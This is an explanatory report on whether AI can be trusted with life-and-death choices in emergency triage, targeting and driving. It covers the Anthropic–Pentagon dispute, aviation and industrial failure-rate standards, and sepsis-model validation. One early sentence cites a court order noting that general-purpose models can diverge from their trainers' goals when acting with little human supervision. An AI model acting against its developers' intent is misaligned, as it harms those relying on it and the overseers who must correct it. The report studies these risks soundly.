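# The gap between current AI decision-making and the demands of life-and-death decisions

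## What counts as a life-and-death decision, and who says AI is not ready

A life-and-death decision is a choice that may foreseeably determine whether a particular person lives or dies. This definition excludes policy choices such as raising a speed limit, which changes how many people die on the roads, but includes a driver's choice of whether to brake for someone standing in front of the car. People usually make life-and-death decisions under uncertainty and can rarely undo them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise on choices like the driver's and, in some settings, make them.

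In an emergency department, a nurse sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need care, which is called triage. A 58-year-old man who complains of indigestion may have just that, or he may be having a heart attack. If the nurse underestimates the urgency (under-triage), he may die in the waiting room, and if the nurse overestimates it (over-triage), he takes a bed that someone else needed.

A drone operator watching a truck through a thermal camera has to decide whether to fire. The law of war requires the operator to attack only military targets (distinction) and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage (proportionality). A driver has less time to decide. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, and the driver may have one second to judge whether the shape beside a parked van is a child about to step out.

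Different as these tasks are, they break down into the same working steps.

| Step | Emergency triage | Attacking a target | Driving in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the situation | Indigestion or heart attack? | Army truck or farm truck? | Child or shadow? |
| Estimate the danger | How likely is the patient to collapse within the hour? | How likely is the truck to be a threat, and who is near it? | How likely is the child to step out? |
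| Choose an action | Bed now, or waiting room | Fire, hold fire or keep watching | Brake, slow down or carry on |
| Weigh the lives affected | This patient against others who need the bed | Civilians nearby against the military advantage | The child against passengers and the car behind |
| Do this dependably | At 4 a.m., with a patient who describes pain oddly | In smoke, in snow, in an unfamiliar country | In rain, at roadworks |
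| Pass to a person when unsure | Call a physician | Ask a commander | Stop safely and call for help |

A system can do well at one step and badly at the next. Software that spots most heart attacks may still leave patients in the waiting room because its designers set the alarm threshold too high. The last step also depends on how much time there is. A nurse can fetch a physician, but a moving car has to do something safe before anyone can take over.

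### Which system, and in what role

The term "AI" covers both general-purpose models and narrow systems, which have little in common. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large model trained for many tasks and not built for any particular safety-critical job. A narrow system, such as a driverless taxi in a mapped city, does one task in stated conditions and is tested for that task. Claude, the model at the centre of the best-known dispute on this subject, is a general-purpose model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California notes that such models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts in the world with little or no human supervision.

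An AI system's role matters as much as what kind of system it is. In decision support, the system recommends and a person decides, whereas an autonomous system acts and a person learns of it afterwards, if at all. A chatbot that suggests a triage level to a nurse is a general-purpose model in a supporting role, and an emergency brake is a narrow system that acts alone, so the safety record of one is almost no evidence about the other. A system in a supporting role can still do harm. Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he sees the greater military risk in generals who over-trust their dashboards.

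Weapons are the hardest to fit into these categories. Here, a fully autonomous weapon means one that selects and attacks targets with no person approving each attack. But in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) starts from the observation that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report a complaint that the United States' definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They point to the Harpy, an Israeli drone of the late 1980s that homes in on radar transmitters. It attacks without further human approval, but its tracking function is simple and its behaviour predictable. They want separate rules for weapons that depend on modern machine learning, including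 systems that only advise on lethal force, partly because some weapons switch between human approval and independent attack depending on the mission.

### Accuracy and reliability

Most of the argument depends on what "reliable" means. A reliable system behaves correctly and predictably across repeated use and changed conditions. People often use the word as if it meant "accurate", but accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right.

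Suppose two triage systems each rate the same 1,000 patients and get 950 right, so both are 95% accurate. The first makes about 5 errors per 100 patients, whoever they are. The second is right for 891 of the 900 patients who speak the hospital's language, but for only 59 of the 100 who need an interpreter. In a clinic where every patient needs an interpreter, the first system would still make about 5 errors per 100 patients, while the second would make about 41, which could not be predicted from its 95% score alone. Such a difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use is called distribution shift.

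Average accuracy also does not show whether a system repeats the same errors. Suppose a system rates the same 100 patients ten times and is again right 95% of the time. If it misjudges the same five patients every time, the hospital can find out what those five have in common and send similar cases to a nurse. If it instead has a random 5% chance of misjudging each patient on each pass, only about 60 of the 100 will get the correct rating all ten times (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and the hospital has no distinct group of patients to send to a nurse.

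Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the term "brittleness" for the sharp drop in performance that often occurs when AI is used in contexts outside its training data, even when the differences would seem irrelevant to a person. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in the desert. Brittleness can also arise when developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. The repeated adjustments fit the weapon to that region and make it perform worse in other places it was trained for. Because the models are partly opaque, such a failure can go unnoticed until combat. This argument is based on the known behavior of machine learning and doesn't include battlefield error rates, but it explains why specialists are less reassured by a good test-range score than a buyer might be.

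### The judgement that AI is not ready

The most quoted verdict came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company would not let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because "frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable models of the day, "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. But he called the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

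That statement expresses two worries, one technical and one about oversight. In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, Amodei spoke of a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that nobody has solved "in a purely technical way". The oversight worry is about who checks an army of drones when no soldiers are there to decide whom to shoot. A more reliable model would resolve the technical worry but not the one about oversight. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gave reliability as the reason for the weapons exception and mentioned fundamental rights only in a separate objection to mass surveillance of Americans.

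Anthropic has an unusually close view of its own models, and Amodei told officials that its proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the company also said in its legal complaint, quoted by Alaska Native News, that it has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and has no confidence that Claude would work reliably or safely there. Its judgment that AI is not ready is therefore an inference from how Claude behaves elsewhere. Calling Claude unproven is a weaker charge than calling it proven unreliable, but it is still serious where a mistake kills, because the burden of proof ordinarily falls on whoever wants to use the system.

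People with military backgrounds and no stake in Claude reached the same conclusion. In *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, Marcus reprinted a comment by Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who called it ludicrous even to suggest putting any large language model, "in its current form", into a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "You're going to kill noncombatants." She also expected such weapons to kill the military's own troops, and doubted that the military understood the technology's limits.

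### What US defence officials answered

Some weeks before Amodei's statement, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a Pentagon memorandum (Department of War, 2026), that frontier models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour follows what people intend. Hegseth thus concedes that the models are imperfect but argues that delay has risks too, which include the deaths of soldiers whose enemy has better machines.

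Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, came closest to addressing reliability itself. He said the military was developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. His main example was a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds for a response. A human operator may not be able to identify the target in that time, and an automatic interception in space endangers few bystanders. He also described a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and asked who could oppose that.

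These are good examples, and they show why the steps are worth separating. In space, a system hardly has to weigh lives. It cannot hand the decision to a person, so the alternative to an unreliable machine is no defence at all. Recognition is still hard. Michael himself told Pirate Wires (2026) that AI might have to tell a decoy from a warhead and then pick a weapon to suit the trajectory. Amodei's sentence about fully autonomous weapons made no exception for cases like these, and Michael is right to criticise that. (Michael says Anthropic's negotiators were willing to grant both exceptions; the company disputes parts of his account.) But an interceptor in orbit is very different from a general-purpose model choosing whom to kill in a town, where recognition is harder and there are civilians to weigh.

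Asked why the Pentagon would not promise in writing to keep Claude from making final targeting decisions without human involvement, Michael also told CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that law and Pentagon policy already barred such use. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said, adding that the country had to prepare for what China was doing. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

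That assurance describes current practice, but it is a weaker constraint on future practice. The policy requires reviews to ensure that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves room for interpretation. According to Bloomberg's article *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. At the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

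The reviews and tests behind the assurance are also under pressure. Michael cited the military's safety qualification tests among the restrictions already in place, but Hegseth, in remarks on an Air University page, said he was "blowing up" barriers, including those in "test and evaluation". In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were building military AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Finding risks may simply mean that a team is doing its job, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but not knowing about monitoring is harder to excuse.

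None of these officials claimed that today's frontier models are reliable enough to choose human targets alone. According to an account that neither side disputed in court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" in a meeting with the company. Michael said of autonomous warfare that "someday it'll be real", with early versions beginning to appear. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) paraphrases a government lawyer at the hearing as calling frontier AI a bit of a black box, which a buyer cannot take apart and check like a rifle. The lawyer was arguing about trust in suppliers, but being unable to inspect a model this way also makes its reliability hard to establish. The two sides disagree mainly about who should set the limits and how much risk the race with China justifies.

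### "Not yet" and "never"

While Amodei and Shanahan made a claim about present machines, others object to delegating life-and-death decisions to any machine. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, describing them as "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". Advisers from the International Committee of the Red Cross feared that large language models could remove human decision-making from the most vital questions of life and death, according to *Why the Military Can't Trust AI* in Foreign Affairs.

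Proof that a weapon kills fewer people by mistake than the best-trained soldiers do would answer Amodei's technical objection that AI is not reliable enough yet, but not Guterres's objection that a machine should never decide that a human being should die. His objection would apply even to a machine that never erred, so it has to be argued on moral grounds rather than with evidence about error rates.

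The claims are easy to confuse because those who hold them often take the same side. Human Rights Watch (2026), which has campaigned for years for a treaty against such weapons, criticised the Pentagon for rejecting Anthropic's limits and urged governments meeting in Geneva to push back. Yet Anthropic was offering to help make the weapons work, and once they worked well enough, the two would no longer agree. Hardly anyone takes the "never" view of road traffic, which would mean that it is wrong in principle for a car to brake by itself.

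Anyone who says AI is "not yet" ready, rather than that it "never" will be, should explain what would be enough. In his statement, Amodei gave no error rate at which he would change his mind, and Michael attached no figures to his levels of autonomy. Without a number, a cautious developer can always ask for more proof, and an impatient buyer can approve almost any system.

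## How low the error rate has to be

Engineers who certify aircraft and chemical plants have set numerical limits on failure rates since the 1960s. They first work out what harm a failure would cause, then decide how often it may occur.

### How engineers set the number

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, sets the allowed probability of a failure according to its severity.

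| Class of failure | Effect on passengers and others | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

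The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to failures that kill many people at once. A failure that kills one or two passengers counts as hazardous, and its limit is a hundred times looser, at one in 10 million. Triage and braking decisions mostly put one or a few lives at risk, so the looser limit is the closer comparison.

The limit of one failure per billion flight hours goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that an aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking this by adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour. The limit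 therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA also warns that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that a favorable calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

This calculation leaves out pilot error because the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate its probability. Manufacturers may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the workload is reasonable. The one-in-a-billion limit has therefore always been a limit for equipment, and applying it to an AI system that takes over the crew's judgement goes beyond its original purpose.

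*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless borrows the approach for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. It weights each broken rule by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest, whereas the FAA's limits for minor and catastrophic failures differ by a factor of a million. The paper partly makes up for this by leaving safety out of its overall reliability score. Otherwise an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a good average.

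Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would kill someone if nothing prevented it, and compare that with the rate they will tolerate. Suppose an unprotected plant would have a fatal explosion every 10 years and the tolerable rate is one in 50,000 years. The safety system then has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it has to act. The standard sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

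| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The plant in the example needs SIL 3. Its safety system may sit idle for years, but it has to work when something goes wrong. According to the extract from the standard in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*, engineers count failures per demand only if demands come at most once a year and no more than twice as often as they test the system. If demands exceed either limit, they count failures per hour.

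Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* gives a formula connecting the two measures for systems that are rarely needed. The hazard rate equals the number of demands in a given time multiplied by the probability of failure on each demand. A shutdown valve that fails once in 1,000 demands, and gets one demand a year, will fail about once in 1,000 years. The same multiplication gives a rough estimate for systems used more often. A triage program that failed once in 1,000 emergencies and handled 1,000 emergencies a day would fail about once a day. A buyer therefore can't judge a system described as "99.9% reliable" without knowing how often it will have to act.

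Hazardous industries generally tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, according to the consultancy Risktec, and treat anything below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Britain's workplace-safety regulator explains in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* that a company may run a risk between these levels only if it has made it as low as reasonably practicable, so a system that just meets the upper limit may still have to improve.

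### What people achieve

Where it has been measured, human performance is much worse than these targets. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023), the largest study of triage, covered 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses there used the Emergency Severity Index, the most common American triage scale, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. An algorithm written by the researchers compared each nurse's rating with what the patient's record later showed. By that test, the nurses got 32.2% of visits wrong, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%.

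The 3.3% is low because it is a share of all emergency department patients, most of whom are in no danger. Among the patients who went on to need life-stabilising treatment, nurses had put only 65.9% in the two most urgent levels, rating about one in three too low. The algorithm had the benefit of hindsight, which nurses don't have at the front desk.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, applied the same method to 5,929 patients with a brain haemorrhage, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack, and found that nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them. Under-triage hardly mattered for heart attacks. Every department in the study had nurses follow a rule for taking a rapid electrocardiogram, and orders for one came within about five minutes whether or not the patient was under-triaged. But under-triaged patients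 with a torn aorta spent 64 minutes longer in the department before transfer or admission. Earlier research cited by Sax and colleagues put the death rate for tears near the heart at 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin. If the triage rating caused the whole delay, it could raise such a patient's risk of dying by somewhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50. This is only a rough estimate, because the study did not count deaths.

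Results for children are worse. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* reports a study of more than a million visits in which nurses rated 34.1% of children correctly and under-triaged 7.4%. A 2026 study of children with behavioural-health complaints at 15 emergency departments, summarised by ALiEM, found that about 34% were rated correctly and 57% were over-triaged.

These figures depend heavily on definitions. The 2025 review *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* puts the accuracy of the main triage scales between 56% and 87%. In its authors' own hospital, under-triage with the Emergency Severity Index was 23.6%, seven times the Californian figure for the same scale. A developer comparing an AI tool with human triage can therefore choose among very different human rates. The rates for AI tools vary too. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in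 primary care* gives a range of 2% to 17.2% for under-triage, and the lowest figure may partly reflect a stricter definition.

Diagnostic errors are even harder to count, because a missed diagnosis goes unnoticed until the patient comes back or dies. Sax and colleagues included only patients whom the emergency department had diagnosed, so they would not have counted someone with a torn aorta who went home with painkillers. Such misses are easy to imagine, because fewer than half of the patients with a torn aorta had chest pain as a main complaint.

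Road deaths provide the best human record. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths*, estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the agency's early estimate of 16,750 deaths for the following six months, a rate of 1.02. Even this record varies by source. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the same six months, partly because the council, a non-profit, also counts deaths away from public roads and deaths up to a year after the crash.

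A rate of 1.10 means one death in about 91 million miles. If cars average 30 miles an hour, that is one death in 3 million hours of driving, about three times the rate of severe accidents that British regulators allowed for all of Concorde's systems together. The 2025 deaths also amount to about 1 in 10,000 of some 340 million Americans. People accept this yearly risk from one another's driving, though it is the most that a hazardous industry, such as a chemical plant, may impose on the public.

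But the average includes drunk drivers. Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026) cites National Safety Council data showing that 30% of road deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver and that speeding was a factor in 29%. Without alcohol-related deaths, the 2025 rate would be roughly 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car with a rate of 1.0 would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than the average sober driver.

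Combat has no comparable figure. The US military attributed about a quarter of its combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire, but that share leaves out civilians, and an error rate would also have to count every time soldiers identified a target correctly or rightly held their fire. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that the public has not seen any evaluation of Lavender and Gospel, the AI systems that selected targets in Gaza. Outsiders therefore have neither of the error rates they would need to check a claim that an AI weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

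### Three standards

Regulators can set a standard for AI in three common ways. They can set an absolute limit on the failure rate, as in aviation. They can require an AI system to be at least as good as a competent person. Or they can require a system acting alone to do better than a person and a system working together.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) defend the absolute standard most firmly, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They reject human performance as a standard for judging military AI because AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict. They also want elected representatives and regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers only to measure it. They argue that AI companies now make that decision themselves and use a supposed arms race with China to justify looser limits. The AI Now Institute, where both work, sees strong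 grounds for a moratorium on military AI until someone supplies the missing evidence.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a good point about unfamiliar failures. A machine might miss fewer heart attacks than nurses do overall, but occasionally send home a patient whom any nurse would have rushed to a bed. The total improves, but different people die, and nobody is watching for that kind of mistake. Their argument is weaker where a person would otherwise do the job, as a nurse would in triage. They note themselves that classic risk analysis did not compare technology with human error because no human could stand in for a nuclear reactor.

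Absolute limits are also partly relative, because they are set by comparison with risks that people already run. British regulators derived Concorde's limit from the accident rate of the day. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose work Khlaaf and Myers West build on, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power equal to the risks of routine living, about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. Setting a fixed number is useful because the limit stays the same when the people doing the job get worse, and a developer cannot relax it by choosing a weak group to compare with.

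The second standard is already in British law. The Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which excludes drunk drivers from the benchmark. The third standard is stated less often. Amodei comes close to it in the weapons dispute, since he supports the partly autonomous weapons already in use but objects to removing the person. On that view, a machine acting alone should be compared with a soldier who has the machine's help.

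An invented hospital group shows how far apart the three can be. Each year, 10,000 of its patients need life-saving treatment immediately. Its nurses miss 3,400 of them, close to the Californian rate. A machine alone would miss 2,000, and nurses who see the machine's advice would miss 1,200, with the same number of false alarms in each case. The absolute limit, taken from the loosest end of SIL 1, is one miss in 10, or 1,000 patients.

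The machine misses fewer patients than the nurses, so the second standard would let it work alone (unless "competent" means the best nurses, who might miss fewer than the machine). Under the third, the hospital would keep the nurses and give them the machine's advice. Under the absolute standard, the hospital couldn't use the machine, and if it applied the standard evenly, it couldn't use the nurses either, with or without advice. But someone has to triage patients. If the hospital applies the limit only to the machine, it keeps missing 3,400 patients, the worst result available. In this case the third standard saves the most people. If the nurses had used the advice badly and missed 2,300 patients, the hospital would have used the machine alone under that standard.

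For a drone over a town, suppose soldiers wrongly attack 10 of every 100 targets and a machine wrongly attacks 5. The machine easily passes the second standard. But an army can usually hold its fire, so it does not have to accept either error rate, and an absolute limit of 1 in 100 would rule out both. An enemy left alone may, however, kill soldiers or civilians later. If nobody stops the incoming missile that Emil Michael described, everyone at the target may die, so a comparison with the alternatives makes more sense there than a fixed limit. The absolute standard works best where doing nothing is safe, as it often is when an army is considering an attack but almost never is when a patient is at the desk.

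### Why scale changes the sum

Small error rates look different once millions of people use a system. Take a hypothetical chatbot that answers 40 million health queries a day. Suppose that 1% of the queries describe an emergency and that the chatbot fails to recognise 1% of those:

40,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 4,000 missed emergencies a day

A system that recognises 99% of emergencies would still miss almost 1.5 million a year. To miss only one a day, it could fail on no more than 1 in 400,000. At 1 in 100,000, the strictest limit of SIL 4, it would miss four a day. The inputs to these calculations are all made up, and a missed emergency would not always lead to a death, because many people would go to hospital whatever the chatbot told them.

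Nurses who recognised 65.9% of the same 400,000 daily emergencies would miss about 136,000 a day, so the number of misses alone does not show that the chatbot is worse than people. Whether it leaves someone worse off depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who was about to call an ambulance but accepted the chatbot's reassurance instead is worse off, while someone who would have asked nobody has lost little.

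A faster system can also increase the number of decisions. If the soldiers in the drone example attack 100 targets, they make 10 wrongful attacks. If the machine halves that error rate but is so quick that the army attacks 1,000 targets with it, there will be 50 wrongful attacks, five times as many.

Scale also makes mistakes happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each see one patient today with the same unusual form of heart attack. If each doctor independently has a 10% chance of missing it, they will miss about 100 patients in total, and almost always between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 hospitals instead rely on the same model, and there is a 10% chance that it never learned this pattern, then there is a 90% chance that it misses nobody and a 10% chance that it misses all 1,000 patients. The average is 100 either way, but the shared model can cause a disaster that independent doctors almost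 never would.

A second opinion helps less when both checkers tend to make the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss a fraction *p* of cases, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they both miss a given case with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Two doctors who each miss 10% of cases will both miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Two identical copies of a model that always give the same answer have a correlation of 1, so the pair still misses 10%.

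Doctors are not fully independent either, because they read the same textbooks and can share the same prejudices. In the Californian triage study, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The study covered more than 5 million visits, so one careless nurse could not have produced this pattern. Still, doctors differ in training, experience and temperament, so if one misjudges a patient, the next may not. The one advantage of a model's blind spot is that its developer can correct it everywhere with a single update, if someone notices it.

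The FAA asks aircraft manufacturers to look for a common cause, such as a shared design error or maintenance mistake, that could disable two supposedly independent systems at once. A hospital that buys a second model to check the first would similarly need to test whether the two miss the same patients.

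## Recognising the situation and knowing when it is unclear

A nurse at a triage desk sees a grey-faced man holding his chest. Software has only measurements, such as his age and pulse or the brightness of each pixel in a camera picture, and must turn them into an assessment such as "probable heart attack" or "army truck". If that assessment is wrong, good judgement at the later steps rarely corrects the decision. The system also needs to detect when a case is unclear, because otherwise nothing will prompt it to call a person.

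### From measurements to a score

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one, developers collect thousands of examples labelled with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what an army truck looks like, so the classifier relies on whatever tended to go with the label in the training pictures. That may be the vehicle's shape, or mud on the road if photographers took most of the army truck pictures in wet weather.

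For each new picture, the classifier computes a raw score for every category it covers. It then usually converts the raw scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p(k) = e^z(k) ÷ [e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n)]

Here z(k) is the raw score for category k, and n is the number of categories. If "army truck" gets a raw score of 6 and "farm truck" gets 1, the probability of an army truck is e^6 ÷ (e^6 + e^1), or about 99.3%.

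These probabilities always add up to 100%. If the classifier covers only those two categories, it has to put a school bus in one of them, and it can easily label the bus an army truck with a probability of 99.3%. The high figure means only that the picture resembles one category far more than the other. Developers can add a category for everything else, but they can train it only on the other things they thought of.

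This is why distribution shift reduces accuracy so much. A classifier that relies on mud to identify army trucks will do well on test pictures from the same collection, because the trucks in them are muddy too. In a dry country, it may miss army trucks that have no mud on them and mistake a muddy tractor from an irrigated field for an army truck.

Inputs can also look normal while their meaning changes. An order for antibiotics usually indicates that a doctor suspects an infection, but it indicates very little in a hospital that gives antibiotics to every surgical patient. A program trained elsewhere would misread that hospital's records without detecting anything unusual in them.

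### A hospital warning that did worse than advertised

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to a severe infection, and its early signs are easy to miss. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version gave each item in the patient's record a fixed weight and combined the weighted items into a score.

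*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. It used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, which means the model put such a pair of patients in the wrong order 37 times in 100.

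Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called this imprecise, though he added that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The Michigan team also excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened. This matters because the model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect infection, so the model could appear accurate by detecting suspicions doctors already had, too late to help patients.

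Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a large set of decision trees and lets each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC was higher than the first version's at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

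| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The sites differed most in the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, even though both had retrained the model on their own patients. The model did worst at the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals. Patients there are sicker and more often develop sepsis after they arrive, which is harder to predict than an infection they already had.

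The results in the last column look better than they should. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases. The definition of sepsis also required that a doctor had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so the study couldn't count patients whose sepsis everyone missed.

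The model does fairly well compared with the staff. In the cases it caught, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The study was not designed to test whether the earlier alerts saved lives.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, give a reason to be careful with the good AUROC figures too. They tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and evaluators usually keep only one per patient. Tuttle and colleagues first kept the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who did not develop it, from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. But a doctor at the bedside does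 not know whether or when sepsis will begin. When the researchers instead checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours to limit interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms silence later alerts that matter. Wong and colleagues, who also scored individual predictions, found a higher AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Local retraining and the choice of method may each explain some of the difference. A hospital that buys the model because of its reported 0.86 still knows little about how often the model will interrupt nurses with false alarms.

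### Calibration and discrimination

At the Boston hospitals, only 14.5% of patients whose sepsis score reached 25 or more had sepsis, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of having it. The score ranks patients, and ranking them well (discrimination) differs from giving each an accurate probability (calibration).

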